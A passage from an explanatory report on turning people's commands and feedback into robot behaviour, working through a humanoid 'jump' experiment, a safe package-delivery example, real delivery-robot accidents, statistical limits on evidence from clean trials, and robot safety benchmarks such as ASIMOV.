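(1/H) × (value now) + (1 − 1/H) × (average value later)

Suppose the instruction "put it down here" is worth 1 point for the current delivery and nothing for later ones. The description "keep glass upright" is worth 0.8 now, because the robot may still choose a slightly worse spot, and 0.6 for each later delivery. If someone supervises every delivery, H is 1 and the instruction is worth more, 1 point against 0.8. If the robot makes four deliveries alone, H is 4, and the instruction averages 1/4 = 0.25 points per delivery while the description averages (0.8 + 3 × 0.6)/4 = 0.65.

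People seem to adjust in roughly this way. In an online experiment, 99 participants played guides and chose advice from menus to tell tourists which mushrooms to pick. Participants mostly gave instructions when a tourist was visiting only one patch, and descriptions when the tourist would also visit patches the guide couldn't see. All but three used both.

A listener can therefore learn something from the form of a remark. An instruction suggests the speaker is thinking about the present case, so the listener should be cautious about applying it elsewhere. In simulations with the participants' advice, a listener that made this inference earned 0.94 points per later choice, compared with 0.79 for one that took the advice literally. But mushroom patches are much simpler than doorsteps, and each guide gave only one remark per tourist.

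The form of an instruction can also mislead a robot about when it applies. "Put it down here" may mean "put it somewhere dry", and a robot that treats it as a one-off will leave the next package in the rain. If it treats the remark as a general rule, it might look for the same spot beside every door. The simplest fix is for the robot to ask "just this time, or always?" and record the answer. A robot that will work unsupervised should also ask for the reason, since the sender probably wouldn't think to say "because it's dry" unprompted.

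### When judging changes the standard

The distinction between a misreading and a change of mind only holds if the person had a standard to begin with, and people often work out their standard while judging. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift* in 2024, after studying people who graded language model outputs. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them decide what those criteria are.

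In one ROSETTA sequence, a person first asked a robot arm to push a ball as far to the right as it could. After watching, they asked for a spinning motion, and then suggested using the gripper to rotate the ball. Finally, they dropped the original goal and said they just wanted to see the ball spin in place. They gave the last video full marks. The person seems to have changed their goal along the way, rather than having wanted a spinning ball all along or correcting ROSETTA's misreading of the first comment.

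People's standards can also become stricter or looser without anyone mentioning it. In the spoon study, ratings of the robot trained on comments fell between the fifth and tenth comments. Hirota and colleagues suggest that people may have been more lenient early on, but with ten participants, the drop could also be due to chance.

To check for this, a team can slip some old pairs of attempts into each new round and see whether the judge still prefers the same ones. If a judge errs in about 13% of comparisons, as experts did in one study of paired clips, two verdicts on the same pair will differ about 23% of the time (2 × 0.13 × 0.87), so two reversals in ten pairs would be normal. Six would be very unlikely by chance. In that case, the team should ask the judge what has changed, then have them redo the old comparisons that matter most rather than average the old and new verdicts, which would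 produce a standard the judge never held.

### Recording versions and catching regressions

If the standard can move, a fixed test written at the start will eventually test for the wrong thing. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, propose letting the tests grow along with the instruction. Their tool is for people who write prompts for language models, but the procedure would also suit robots:

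1. The software suggests cases that are ambiguous under the current instruction and shows what the model does with them.
2. When the person sees a bad result, they mark it and give a short reason.
3. The software generates several similar cases, and the person labels those quickly.
4. The person revises the instruction. The software then runs the old and new versions on every case collected so far and compares the results.

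In a study with 16 people, this led to more detailed instructions, with explicit boundaries and examples, than an ordinary tool did. Participants also built larger test sets and were more satisfied. The main difference for robots is how long each revision takes to test. A new prompt takes seconds, while a new reward function may need hours of training, so a robotics team will want to collect several comments before each revision.

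Without saved cases, a revision can easily break something that used to work, which programmers call a *regression*. In one ROSETTA sequence, the reward code for picking up an apple mistakenly set the gripper's target 10 centimetres too high. The robot learned the task anyway, partly by luck. The next version had the same mistake, but this time the robot kept reaching for the apple without lowering the gripper far enough, and its success rate was zero. The person's latest comment had nothing to do with the fault, so rewording it would not have helped.

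ROOT's tree of past attempts shows one way to organise the history. For a small team, a shared folder and a spreadsheet are probably enough, provided that each version has:

- the command in the person's own words, and the reading in use
- every requirement still in force, with the comment it came from and whether it applies once or always
- the reward code, the trained policy and the simulator settings
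- the videos, and who judged them, when and how

After each revision, the robot should repeat the saved cases, including the ones it has always passed, enough times to catch infrequent faults. If a new fault shows up in 5% of runs, 20 runs will miss it 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A hundred runs will miss it less than 1% of the time, and in simulation they usually take little compute compared with training.

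People can catch regressions that no saved case covers. After each revision, ROSETTA surveyed people on whether the robot had become worse at anything they had previously requested, and whether it had changed in ways they hadn't asked for. Both questions are worth copying, because a person who asked for a higher jump and got one may not think to mention that the robot now lands with a crash.

### Robots that ignore the words

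All of this assumes that the robot's behaviour depends on what people say. That isn't guaranteed for a vision-language-action model, which turns images and words directly into movements. Two studies from 2025 tested such models on altered versions of LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms.

*LIBERO-Plus* changed the tasks in seven ways, including the camera angle, the robot's starting position and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes to the camera or the starting position could reduce success from 95% to below 30%, but rewording the instruction had little effect because the models tended to ignore it completely. *LIBERO-PRO* found that models scoring above 90% on the standard tasks behaved the same way when given garbled instructions. They also kept making grasping movements after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object. The models had largely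 memorised what to do in each scene.

This can happen when the training data pairs each scene with only one task, because the model can then infer the task from the picture alone. But the models that Xu and Wu tested did worse when instructions left out objects and destinations, so the words had at least some influence on them.

A team can check its own model in an afternoon by keeping the scene fixed and changing only the words:

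| Instruction | What a robot that uses the words should do |
|---|---|
| "Put the cup on the left shelf" | Put it on the left shelf |
| "The cup goes on the left-hand shelf" | The same |
| "Put the cup on the right shelf" | Put it on the right shelf |
| No instruction, or nonsense | Stop, ask, or at least behave differently |

The third row is the most informative. A robot that ignores language will pass the first two rows if it happens to favour the left shelf, so passing a test that uses only paraphrases doesn't show that a robot understands the instruction.

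If the robot fails this check, rewording the command has no effect. The team could retrain the model on scenes where different commands call for different actions, or switch to a method with an explicit goal, such as reward code. Reward code needs a similar check, because a language model may respond to a comment by returning the old function, as happened in the ROSETTA test without grounding. Comparing the old and new code before training starts takes a minute.

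## The command "jump" worked through

Researchers have twice given simulated robots the command "jump" and asked people to judge the results. In 2015, an online crowd said whether each movement obeyed the command, but nobody revised the robots' behaviour in response. In 2024, a language model used people's judgments to rewrite the reward function after every round.

### Twitch Plays Robotics

*Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind* (Anetsberger and Bongard, 2016) describes the earlier experiment. Anetsberger and Bongard streamed a simulated robot for 22 days on Twitch, a website where people mostly watch others play video games, and 424 people took part. Viewers could type any command into the chat, and every three minutes the most popular suggestion became the robot's new command. During those three minutes the robot made six different movements of 30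 seconds each, and viewers answered yes or no to whether it was obeying. The stream reached viewers 10 to 20 seconds late, so the robot changed colour with each movement and viewers named the colour in their answer to show which movement they were judging.

"Jump" became the command 385 times, compared with 58 for "walk forward", the second most common. Two robots alternated hourly. One had three segments joined by two hinges, and the other had four legs and six hinges.

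Software swung each hinge on both robots back and forth with a random size, speed and timing, whatever the command was, so the movements were not attempts to jump. Under "jump", about 78% of the movements that got any answer got only "no". This doesn't show strong agreement between people, because across all commands a judged movement received an average of 1.18 answers, so usually only one person had judged it.

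Anetsberger and Bongard then tested whether a neural network could learn to predict these verdicts:

1. They ran 1,712 of the "jump" movements again in the simulator. This time they recorded which parts of the robot were touching the floor at each of more than 3,000 time steps.
2. They gave each movement an approval score, (yes − no) / (yes + no). It is 1 if every answer was yes and −1 if every answer was no.
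3. They trained a network to predict the score from the touch record alone. It had one input for each body part and one output that fed back into itself, which let it build up a prediction over time. This comes to four adjustable weights for the simpler robot and eight for the other.
4. For each robot, they trained on a random half of the movements and tested on the other half, then repeated this 100 times with different halves.

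A network that always predicted "no" would be right 78% of the time without learning anything. To prevent this, the researchers split the movements into those with only "no" answers and the rest, and gave the two groups equal weight when calculating the error.

On the held-out movements, the trained networks made smaller errors than networks with random weights, and smaller errors on the real verdicts than on shuffled ones. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the 100 tests reused the same movements, so they weren't independent and the p-values probably exaggerate the evidence. For both robots, approval also correlated with a simple feature of the movements, and was lower the more time some part of the body spent on the floor. Anetsberger and Bongard say it is unclear whether the networks relied on this feature or on something subtler.

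The networks predicted approval only for movements that had already finished. Nobody used these predictions to choose or improve the next movement, so the experiment stopped after the fourth step of the loop without teaching the robot to jump.

An engineer could also have trained a robot to raise the predicted approval. But a touch record contains no information about height, so this training would probably have favoured a robot that just lifts its legs, as did the earlier reward that only counted seconds with both feet off the ground.

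### Copying a human hop

Engineers can avoid some of this by starting from recordings of people. In *Words into Action*, Kumar, Essa and Ha (2023) taught a simulated humanoid called Digit to "hop forward" without writing a reward for hopping. A model trained on motion-capture data turned the words into a moving human figure. Software then found poses that put the robot's hands and feet in matching positions, and the robot trained to imitate them. Copying the joint angles would not have worked, because Digit's legs are shaped more like a bird's than a person's.

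The person could also revise the command. When "kick" produced a movement too sudden for the robot, the user said "slow down". A language model changed the command to a slow kick and restarted training from the existing kick, which took about 40 million fewer steps than starting again. (Training a skill from scratch took 330 million steps, or about three hours.)

The recordings show what hopping normally looks like, including the crouch and the arm swing, so nobody has to think of these details. But they also determine how the robot interprets the command. If most people in them hop on the spot, a robot told to "hop" will probably do the same, whatever the speaker meant.

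### Six reward functions a round

The command in the 2024 experiment, which used no recordings, was to make a simulated humanoid "jump like a real human". The method, *in-context preference learning* (ICPL), relies on a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt without retraining. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, describes the experiment again and gives the reward code from every round.

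A round is much like one of Eureka's, except that a person picks the winner:

1. GPT-4o writes six reward functions, and the robot trains from scratch on each one.
2. A volunteer watches the six videos and enters the numbers of the best and the worst.
3. The software sends both reward functions back to GPT-4o, labelled good and bad, with figures showing how each term changed during training. It adds the same figures for earlier winners and a description of how the winning code has changed from round to round.
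4. GPT-4o writes six new reward functions based on the good one.

After the last round, the volunteer picks a favourite from the winners of all the rounds. The language model never receives the volunteer's reasons for preferring one video to another.

Two choices a round seems like very little feedback. To compare ICPL with methods that ask about pairs of clips, the researchers converted the choices into comparisons. Finding the best of K clips takes K − 1 comparisons, because each one eliminates a clip. Finding the worst of the clips that are left takes K − 2. Over N rounds, that makes N × (2K − 3) comparisons, and choosing between the N winners takes another N − 1. The total is

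N × (2K − 3) + (N − 1) = (K − 1) × 2N − 1

With six clips and five rounds, this is 5 × 10 − 1 = 49. The published jumping trial ran for six rounds, which would give 59.

This overstates how much the volunteer tells the system. In five rounds they make only 11 choices, two per round and one at the end. There are 30 ways to pick a best and a worst from six clips, so each round provides at most 4.9 bits, and the whole experiment about 27. A reward function contains far more detail than that, so nearly all of it has to come from the language model, with the volunteer mostly guiding it. The volunteer also spends most of the experiment waiting, because training made each experiment last two to three days.

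### How much the choices helped

Nobody has a score for human-like jumping, so the researchers also tested ICPL on tasks that do have one. The table shows results for making a four-legged robot (Ant) and a humanoid run as fast as possible, and higher scores are better. ICPL's simulated judge chose by the true score. The figures for learned reward models are the best results from three earlier methods.

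| Method | Comparisons | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model, simulated judge | 49 | 5.99 | 3.67 |
| Learned reward model, simulated judge | 15,000 | 8.54 | 6.16 |
| GPT-4o writes 30 reward functions with no feedback | 0 | 9.35 | 8.31 |
| ICPL, simulated judge | 49 | 12.04 | 9.23 |
| ICPL, human volunteers | up to 49 | 11.14 | 8.39 |

ICPL with 49 comparisons beat the earlier methods with 15,000, but so did GPT-4o with no feedback. Most of the advantage therefore came from having a language model write the code. The volunteers' choices improved the Ant's running but made almost no difference to the humanoid's. The comparison is slightly unfair to the volunteers, because the no-feedback result is the best of 30 by the true score, which the volunteers never saw.

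One volunteer's choices show how the process can work despite mistakes. In the first round of humanoid running, they picked a robot that scored 4.52 over one that scored 5.94, because the two ran in slightly different directions and the slower one looked faster. In the fourth round, they again did not pick the best robot. Their chosen robots' scores still rose from 4.52 to 6.98 over the five rounds. A wrong choice does limited harm if the chosen robot is nearly as good as the best one and more rounds follow.

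### Choosing the robot that failed to jump

The most common jump was what the researchers call a "leg-lift jump". The robot raises one leg, which lifts its centre of mass, and pushes off with the other. It then lowers the raised leg to stay in the air longer. Its feet leave the floor, so the behaviour would pass a test that measured only clearance.

In the first round, the volunteer chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never got off the ground. They passed over one that did a leg-lift jump. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped, much as a person does.

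The volunteer's first choice was an error by any simple measure of jumping, but Yu and colleagues report that reward functions that produced the leg-lift jump improved little in later rounds and never led to a more human-like one. An automatic search that kept the highest jump in each round could easily have got stuck on the leg-lift jump. The volunteer was judging which attempt could become a good jump, which depends on knowing how people jump.

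The earlier calculation used the same choice to update the probabilities of three readings of "jump". ICPL has no such list of readings, and the language model receives the preference only as a label on a piece of code.

### What changed in the code

The published reward function had the same four terms in all six rounds:

reward = e^(r/T₁) + e^(−d/T₂) + e^(−f/T₃) + e^(−b/T₄)

Here r is how far the torso has risen since the last time step (zero if it has fallen), d is how far it has moved horizontally, f is the force on the feet, and b is the average angle of the knee and ankle joints. Each T is a *temperature*, and the lower it is, the more sharply its term responds to small changes.

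| Round | Rise (T₁) | Horizontal movement (T₂) | Force on feet (T₃) | Joint angle (T₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The change to the first term probably mattered most. Suppose the torso rises 3 centimetres in one time step. In round one this earns e^(0.03/0.1) = 1.35 points, which is 0.35 more than standing still. In round six it earns e^(0.03/0.03) = 2.72 points, or 1.72 more.

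The lower temperature also favours speed. A robot could rise 3 centimetres in each of two steps, or 6 centimetres in the first and none in the second. The quicker rise scores about 5% more in round one (2.82 points against 2.70) and 54% more in round six (8.39 against 5.44). Pushing hard with both legs is a good way to rise quickly, which may be why this change helped.

The other terms are odder. According to a comment in the code, the joint term encourages the legs to extend and contract, but the formula gives the most points when the joints are at their neutral angle, which for this robot is probably a straight leg. In round five GPT-4o made the term stricter, so a bend in one joint could no longer cancel out a bend in another. The robot still bent its legs. By then an average bend of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, lost over 99% of the point, so a deep crouch scored hardly any lower than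 a slight one.

In round four, GPT-4o raised the temperature for horizontal movement and wrote in a comment that this would penalise the movement more, but a higher temperature penalises it less. Comments in generated reward code can't be relied on, so reviewers should work through a few numbers.

If the simulator reports force in newtons, the force term acts as a one-point bonus for having both feet in the air, although it appears to penalize stamping. A humanoid weighing tens of kilograms presses on the floor with hundreds of newtons just by standing, which takes the term to practically zero even in round one. A violent landing therefore scores no lower on this term than standing still.

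None of the four terms mentions a crouch or a push with both legs, so the code doesn't include the volunteer's reading of "jump". The robot still jumped that way because the volunteer kept choosing robots that did. Training is partly random, so retraining with the same reward function might produce a leg-lift jump instead. A team that gets a jump it likes should therefore keep the trained policy as well as the code, then retrain several times to see how often the code alone produces the same behaviour.

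A one-sentence reason from the volunteer would probably have helped. The simulator measured the force on each foot separately, so if the volunteer had said "it should push off with both legs", GPT-4o could have based the reward on whichever foot was pushing less. RDA used much the same reward for the robot that had to push a box with both hands.

### Seventeen votes to three

To test the result, the researchers recruited 20 new volunteers and showed them two videos in random order. One showed the jump from the rounds with a human judge. The other showed the jump from a reward function that GPT-4o had itself chosen as the best of 30 it wrote without any feedback. Seventeen volunteers preferred the jump developed with the human judge, and three preferred the other.

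The 2024 work and the November 2025 follow-up both report this vote. The numbers and the volunteers' ages, sexes and education are identical, so both reports almost certainly describe the same experiment.

If the two jumps were equally appealing, a split at least as lopsided as 17–3 would happen by chance about once in 400 tries. The share of similar viewers who would prefer the human-judged jump is probably between 62% and 97%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 17–3 split corresponds to a reward difference of 1.7, while ROOT's lead over earlier methods was at most 0.53.

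However, all 20 people judged the same two videos. Their votes are good evidence that one jump looks better than the other, but little evidence that ICPL would produce a better jump next time. A single volunteer guided the published trial, which the researchers present as successful without giving a success rate for the jump. To measure reliability, a team would need to repeat the whole process with perhaps ten different volunteers and have viewers compare all the results. The viewers were also aged 23 to 28 and mostly graduate students, although that probably matters less for a jump than it would for a delivery.

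The vote doesn't isolate the effect of the human judge either. The winning jump went through several rounds of revision, with training figures sent back each time, while the other came from a single batch, so the revisions could explain some of the difference. GPT-4o may also have chosen badly from its 30 candidates, since Yu and colleagues say that language models have difficulty judging these robots from video. A fairer test would keep the rounds and replace only the judge, for example with a program that always picks the highest jump. If the volunteer's first choice was as important as it seems, that version should get stuck on the leg-lift.

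Models much better than GPT-4o are now available, and a current one would probably write better reward functions from the start. It might include a two-legged crouch without prompting, which would leave the volunteer less to correct. Models that judge video have improved too, but ROOT's results suggest that they still miss differences in how a robot moves. The person's first-round choice is therefore the part of the experiment that a newer model is least certain to reproduce.

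### The specification so far

The six rounds amount to a fairly specific reading of "jump like a real human". Some of it came from the volunteer's choices and some from GPT-4o's first guess, which the volunteer never questioned. Written out as a checklist, it looks like this:

| The robot should | Who settled it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Bend both legs and lower its upper body before take-off | The volunteer | Knee and hip angles, torso height |
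| Push off with both legs, without lifting one first | The volunteer | Force under each foot just before take-off |
| Get both feet off the floor | The volunteer and GPT-4o | Force under both feet drops to zero |
| Raise its torso quickly | GPT-4o | Torso height over time |
| Go straight up | GPT-4o | Horizontal distance from take-off to landing |

No robot met all the requirements in the first round, and the volunteer was willing to waive the third. That requirement still belongs on the list because a finished jump has to meet it, even if a promising early attempt doesn't.

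The last row needs checking with the volunteer who gave the command. Every published version of the reward discourages horizontal movement, but people often jump forwards, and nobody seems to have asked the volunteer which was meant. A team could settle this by showing the volunteer one vertical jump and one forward jump.

Several other points are still open:

- *Height.* The reward has no target, so the robot gains by jumping as high as it can. A person who says "jump" may want a small hop.
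- *Number.* Every rise earns points, so the robot also gains by jumping again. Nothing in the code tells it to stop after one.
- *Landing.* The code has no term for staying upright or for landing softly. The volunteer may have taken the landing into account, but the next reward function could lose it without any of the four terms changing much.
- *Arms.* People swing their arms when they jump. The simulator measured the shoulders and elbows, but the reward ignored them.
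- *Surroundings.* The reward uses no information about obstacles or people nearby, so the checklist doesn't cover a low ceiling or a child standing next to the robot.
- *Which human.* A basketball player and a child with a skipping rope both jump like real humans.

The command in this experiment was also easier than "jump" alone, because "like a real human" gave the volunteer a standard to apply and the robot had roughly the right body for it. A plain "jump" command to a four-legged robot would include no such standard, and most of the checklist would have to change.

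## The command "deliver this package safely" worked through

A safe delivery is harder to specify than a jump because the sender mostly cares about what should not happen. Suppose someone tells a pavement robot to "deliver this package safely" to a friend, Mia, who lives a kilometre away. The package is a glass vase, and the robot travels at 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace.

### What "safely" covers

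*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) describes a safe robot as one that carries out its instructions without harming people, damaging property or breaking itself. For a delivery, the categories of people and property each need to be divided further. The robot should keep its distance from bystanders but has to approach the recipient, and the package needs more care than other property because the robot is carrying it.

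| Who or what | Hard limit | Matter of degree |
|---|---|---|
| Package | Never drop it | How much it tilts and shakes |
| Bystanders | Never drive into anyone | How close to pass, and how fast |
| Property | Never hit glass or a parked car | Whether to cut across a lawn |
| Recipient | Never give it to someone who can't hold it | How late it can arrive |
| Robot | Never enter deep water | Wear from kerbs and rough ground |

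The robot's software needs to treat the two kinds of condition differently. A matter of degree can be a term in a reward function, where a bit more shaking is acceptable if it saves enough time. A hard limit should be a separate check that no saving can override.

Suppose engineers instead put everything in the reward, with 1 point for each minute saved and a penalty of 100 points for hitting someone. A shortcut through a car park saves two minutes but has a 0.5% chance of hitting someone. The robot gains 2 points and loses 0.5 on average, so it takes the shortcut. With a penalty of 1,000 points it would refuse, but it would still accept a 0.1% chance for the same two minutes. Under any finite penalty, the robot will risk hitting someone if doing so saves enough time.

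Engineers can't just forbid all risk, though, because then the robot could never leave the building. The limit has to apply to something the robot controls, such as its speed near people. Its stopping distance is

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

If the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 1 metre to stop from 6 km/h and about 20 centimetres from 2 km/h. Harder braking would shorten both distances but might tip the vase over.

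### When two conditions conflict

Hard limits can also conflict with each other or with the task. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot is ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous place but also has a rule to protect itself, so it runs in circles around the fuel.

A delivery robot can get stuck in a more ordinary way. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. (Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that a similar feature in an earlier model is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".) Stopping makes sense in a factory, where people can keep out of the robot's way, but a robot that stops on a pavement becomes an obstacle.

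Suppose the robot needs a gap of T seconds between passers-by to get through a narrow stretch, and people pass at random, on average one every g seconds. A standard formula from traffic engineering gives its average wait:

g × (e^(T/g) − 1) − T

Suppose the robot needs a 15-second gap between passersby. It waits about 4 seconds if someone passes every 30 seconds on average, but about 7 minutes if someone passes every 3 seconds. A rule that works well on a quiet street would therefore stall the robot on a busy one, and a team that tested only on the quiet street would not discover the problem.

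### Three rounds of revision

Under the ask-or-act rule, it is worth quickly asking the sender whether the robot may leave the package on the doorstep. The sender replies that the robot should hand it over. The first interpretation of the command is therefore "hand the package to someone at Mia's address, unbroken, without touching anyone on the way". The robot makes all its attempts in simulation.

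In the first round, the robot drives at full speed past an old man with a walking stick, 20 centimetres away, and he steps off the kerb into the road to avoid it. The vase arrives intact and the robot has touched nobody, so it has done what the reading required. The sender says, "It can't go past people like that." The reading was wrong, so the sender adds, "Keep at least a metre from people, and stop if you can't."

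In round two, the robot gives the man plenty of room. Then it reaches a bakery where the pavement is narrow and someone passes every three seconds. It stops in the middle for seven minutes, and a woman has to push her pram into the road to get round it. The sender had thought of a metre as a hard limit, but after watching this, they treat it as a matter of degree. They change the rule to "Keep a metre away where there's room. Where there isn't, go very slowly and let people pass first. Only wait where a wheelchair can get by."

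In round three, the robot gets past the bakery at 2 km/h and rings Mia's bell. A five-year-old opens the door. The robot unlocks its lid, and the child lifts out the vase and drops it. The robot has again obeyed the command, because it handed an unbroken vase to someone at the right address. The sender says only an adult should take the vase, then realises there may not be one at home.

The command now reads:

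> Take this glass vase to Mia's house and hand it to her or another adult. Keep it upright. Never drive into anyone. Keep at least a metre from people where there's room. Where there isn't, go very slowly and let them pass first. Wait only where a wheelchair can get by. If no adult comes to the door within five minutes, bring the vase back. It doesn't matter if it's late.

Some of this is still vague. Engineers have to turn "very slowly" into a number, such as 2 km/h, and should show the sender what that looks like. They should also add the man with the walking stick and the queue at the bakery to the saved cases the robot repeats after each revision.

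Each addition came from something the sender saw go wrong. None of the three attempts included a busy road crossing, so the command has no rule about one.

### What two accidents add

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. According to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, a bus driver braked sharply to avoid it, and several standing passengers fell. The bus still hit the robot and pushed it along the road. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured, although nobody on the bus asked for an ambulance.

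The command above would not have ruled this out. The passengers were hurt because the bus driver reacted to the robot, which didn't drive into anyone. The man who stepped off the kerb in round one was in danger for the same reason, but the sender responded with a rule about distance on pavements, which doesn't protect people on a bus.

Estonia's rule for delivery robots is broader. A robot crossing a road must make sure that it is safe to do so, give way, and not endanger other road users, according to a transport official in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*. That covers the passengers, but it doesn't specify how sure the robot has to be that crossing is safe. Starship Technologies, which developed the robot, said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused it, according to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a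 red light, crashed and fled the scene*. The lights for pedestrians and for vehicles also lined up from where the robot stood, and its light sensor was not working properly. The robot probably misread the signal, so an instruction to obey red lights would not have helped. The command lacked a condition for what to do when the robot can't read the signal reliably.

The transport company also said that the robot fled. Starship disputes this, saying its staff moved the robot to the kerb, where it waited for about ten minutes. The staff thought the situation was clear because the bus had left and they saw no emergency vehicles, but the people who had fallen were inside the bus. Few senders would think to specify what the robot should do after a crash, but Estonia's rules require the operator to make sure the robot stops and poses no further danger and, if the operator can tell that someone is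 hurt, to notify the emergency services.

Whether a robot in doubt should stop depends on where it is. ZDNet Korea's *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’…반복 사고에 안전성 논란* reports that in January 2026 a delivery robot in Miami stopped on a railway line and a train hit it. Two more sentences would cover both accidents: "If you aren't sure it's safe to cross a road or railway, wait on the pavement and call for help. Once you've started, don't stop until you're across unless something is in your way."

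### What fifty clean deliveries show

A short video of a robot jumping shows nearly everything the judge cares about. A video of an uneventful delivery shows much less, because the sender wants to know what the robot would do if a child ran out in front of it, which doesn't happen on most trips.

Suppose the robot harms someone in 1 of every 1,000 deliveries. The chance that 50 deliveries in a row are harmless is

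0.999⁵⁰ = 0.951

A team that watches 50 of this robot's deliveries therefore has a 95% chance of seeing no harm, which is also what it would see with a perfectly safe robot.

The calculation also works in the other direction. If the harm rate is p, the chance of n clean deliveries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this to 5% and solve for p. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, the answer is

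p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time.

| Clean deliveries | Highest plausible harm rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 17 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 4,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The third row is a real case. Starship told the German news agency dpa that its robots had already got through the Tallinn junction more than 4,000 times (Rhein-Zeitung, *Estland*, 2026). A clean record of that length can't rule out an accident rate of about one in 1,300 crossings.

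To show that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 harm-free deliveries, which would take one robot about four years at 20 trips a day. A robot that only just meets the standard has a 95% chance of failing this test by harming someone at least once in 30,000 trips. A robot ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. After one harmful delivery, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the team would need around 47,000 deliveries in total.

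Strictly, the count also restarts whenever someone changes the robot's software. The feedback loop is supposed to change the robot every round, so a team has to stop revising and test a frozen version to collect this kind of evidence.

People disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm is acceptable. Starship says its robots have made 11 million deliveries. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 1,100 of those deliveries would have harmed someone.

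### The assumption behind the numbers

All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use, with the same mix of streets, weather, light and people. It also assumes that the trials are independent, but 50 trips along one route at 10 a.m. would test much the same conditions each time.

In Tallinn, the trouble apparently came from a combination of darkness, a lit billboard and two sets of lights in line. Nobody has published how many of the 4,000 crossings took place in those conditions. If it was 200, the bound for those crossings would be 3/200, or 1 in 67. An overall average can hide a situation in which the robot is dangerous, and people who use that crossing after dark would face the higher risk.

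A thousand simulated robots could make 30,000 deliveries in an afternoon without anyone getting hurt. But the bound then applies to harm in the simulator. If the simulated traffic lights are always easy to read, a million runs without harm would provide no evidence about the billboard. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots controlled by AI, adds that resetting the simulation after each run does not show that a robot can recover physically. If a simulated robot falls over at a crossing, the reset returns it to the depot, so the run doesn't test whether a real robot could get up and out of the road.

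Deliberately chosen hard cases need far fewer runs. Suppose a child runs out in front of the robot in 1 of every 1,000 deliveries. A team stages this 300 times, in simulation or with a dummy on a test track, and the robot always stops in time. The harm rate in that situation is then probably below 1 in 100, so this kind of accident should happen in fewer than

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 deliveries

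To establish the same bound from ordinary trips, the team would need about 300,000 of them, because 299,700 would have no child running out.

This needs a reasonable estimate of how often children run out, and staged children who behave like real ones. It also covers only one danger, so somebody has to think of the others, which is the same difficulty the sender had with the command. Accident reports are a good source of other dangers because they include combinations that nobody would have invented. A team could add the Tallinn billboard and the Miami railway line to its list of cases at once, then vary the light, the angle and the traffic.

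### Testing whether a model recognises danger

Sermanet and colleagues used a similar idea to build *ASIMOV*, a large set of test questions about physical safety. They used AI models to turn hospital injury reports and photographs from homes and offices into risky situations. For example, a model might add a small child to a picture of a robot at work. The model under test then has to decide whether an instruction is undesirable in that situation.

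*ASIMOV-2.0*, which Jindal and colleagues released later in 2025, adds video and questions about the limits of a particular robot's body. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models at the time, did well when a danger was described in words. They identified the likely type of injury 92% of the time on average. They did worse in three areas that matter more for a robot:

- *Consequences.* The best score for judging whether an action would make an injury more or less likely was 74%.
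- *Video.* Every family of models was worse at recognising risks in video than in text. The gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.
- *The robot's own limits.* The models had to point to objects that a robot could safely handle, given a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". They broke the rule in 39% to 75% of cases.

Timing was a problem too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment when someone could have prevented an injury were off by an average of 0.75 seconds. In that time, the robot with the vase would travel 1.25 metres, more than its stopping distance.

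These models are now more than a year old. Google DeepMind introduced another version, *ASIMOV-Agentic*, in July 2026. Parada explains that it tests whether the model controlling a robot refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain, as the Tallinn robot needed to do. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) covers the newest addition, which tests whether people can trick a robot's model into doing harm.

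The 3/n rule applies to these tests too. *ASIMOV-2.0* has 319 situations described in text, so a model with a perfect score could still get 1 in 100 situations of that kind wrong. The researchers had five people answer each question and removed situations where the answers differed too much. This is reasonable for a test that needs correct answers, but it leaves out cases where people disagree about what is safe, which might well have included the bakery queue.

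*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots that work without supervision, calls *ASIMOV-Agentic* necessary but insufficient. The test checks how a model behaves under test conditions, but it doesn't certify the whole robot or determine what the robot may do at a particular site. A model could pass the test and still run on a robot with a faulty light sensor.

### Rules written in ordinary language

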